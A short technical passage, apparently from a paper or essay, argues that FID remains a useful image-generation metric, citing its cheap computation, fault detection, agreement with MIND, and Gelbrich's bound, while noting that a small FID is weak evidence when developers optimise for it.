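FID takes little compute, and researchers have almost a decade of results to compare with. With 50,000 samples, it reliably detects serious faults. When Yang and colleagues made a many-step generator produce images in one step without retraining, its FID rose from 2.59 to 292. Berthet and colleagues found that MIND and FID agreed closely during a training run, which suggests that FID's Gaussian formula does little harm when the model isn't trained to lower its FID.

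Many complaints about FID come from treating it as a measure of how good each image looks. COCO contains more cluttered scenes than Stable Diffusion produces, so FID correctly got worse as the images became simpler. ImageReward rates images one at a time, so it can't detect that a collection has too little variety. Splitting FD into axes, as Lee and Kim do, requires only the means and covariances that developers already calculate.

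By Gelbrich's bound, a large FID implies that the real and generated features are far apart in W2, apart from sampling error, just as an accurate classifier implies that TV is large. A small FID doesn't guarantee that the features are close, and it is even weaker evidence of closeness if the developers trained the model on FID or chose its settings to minimise it.
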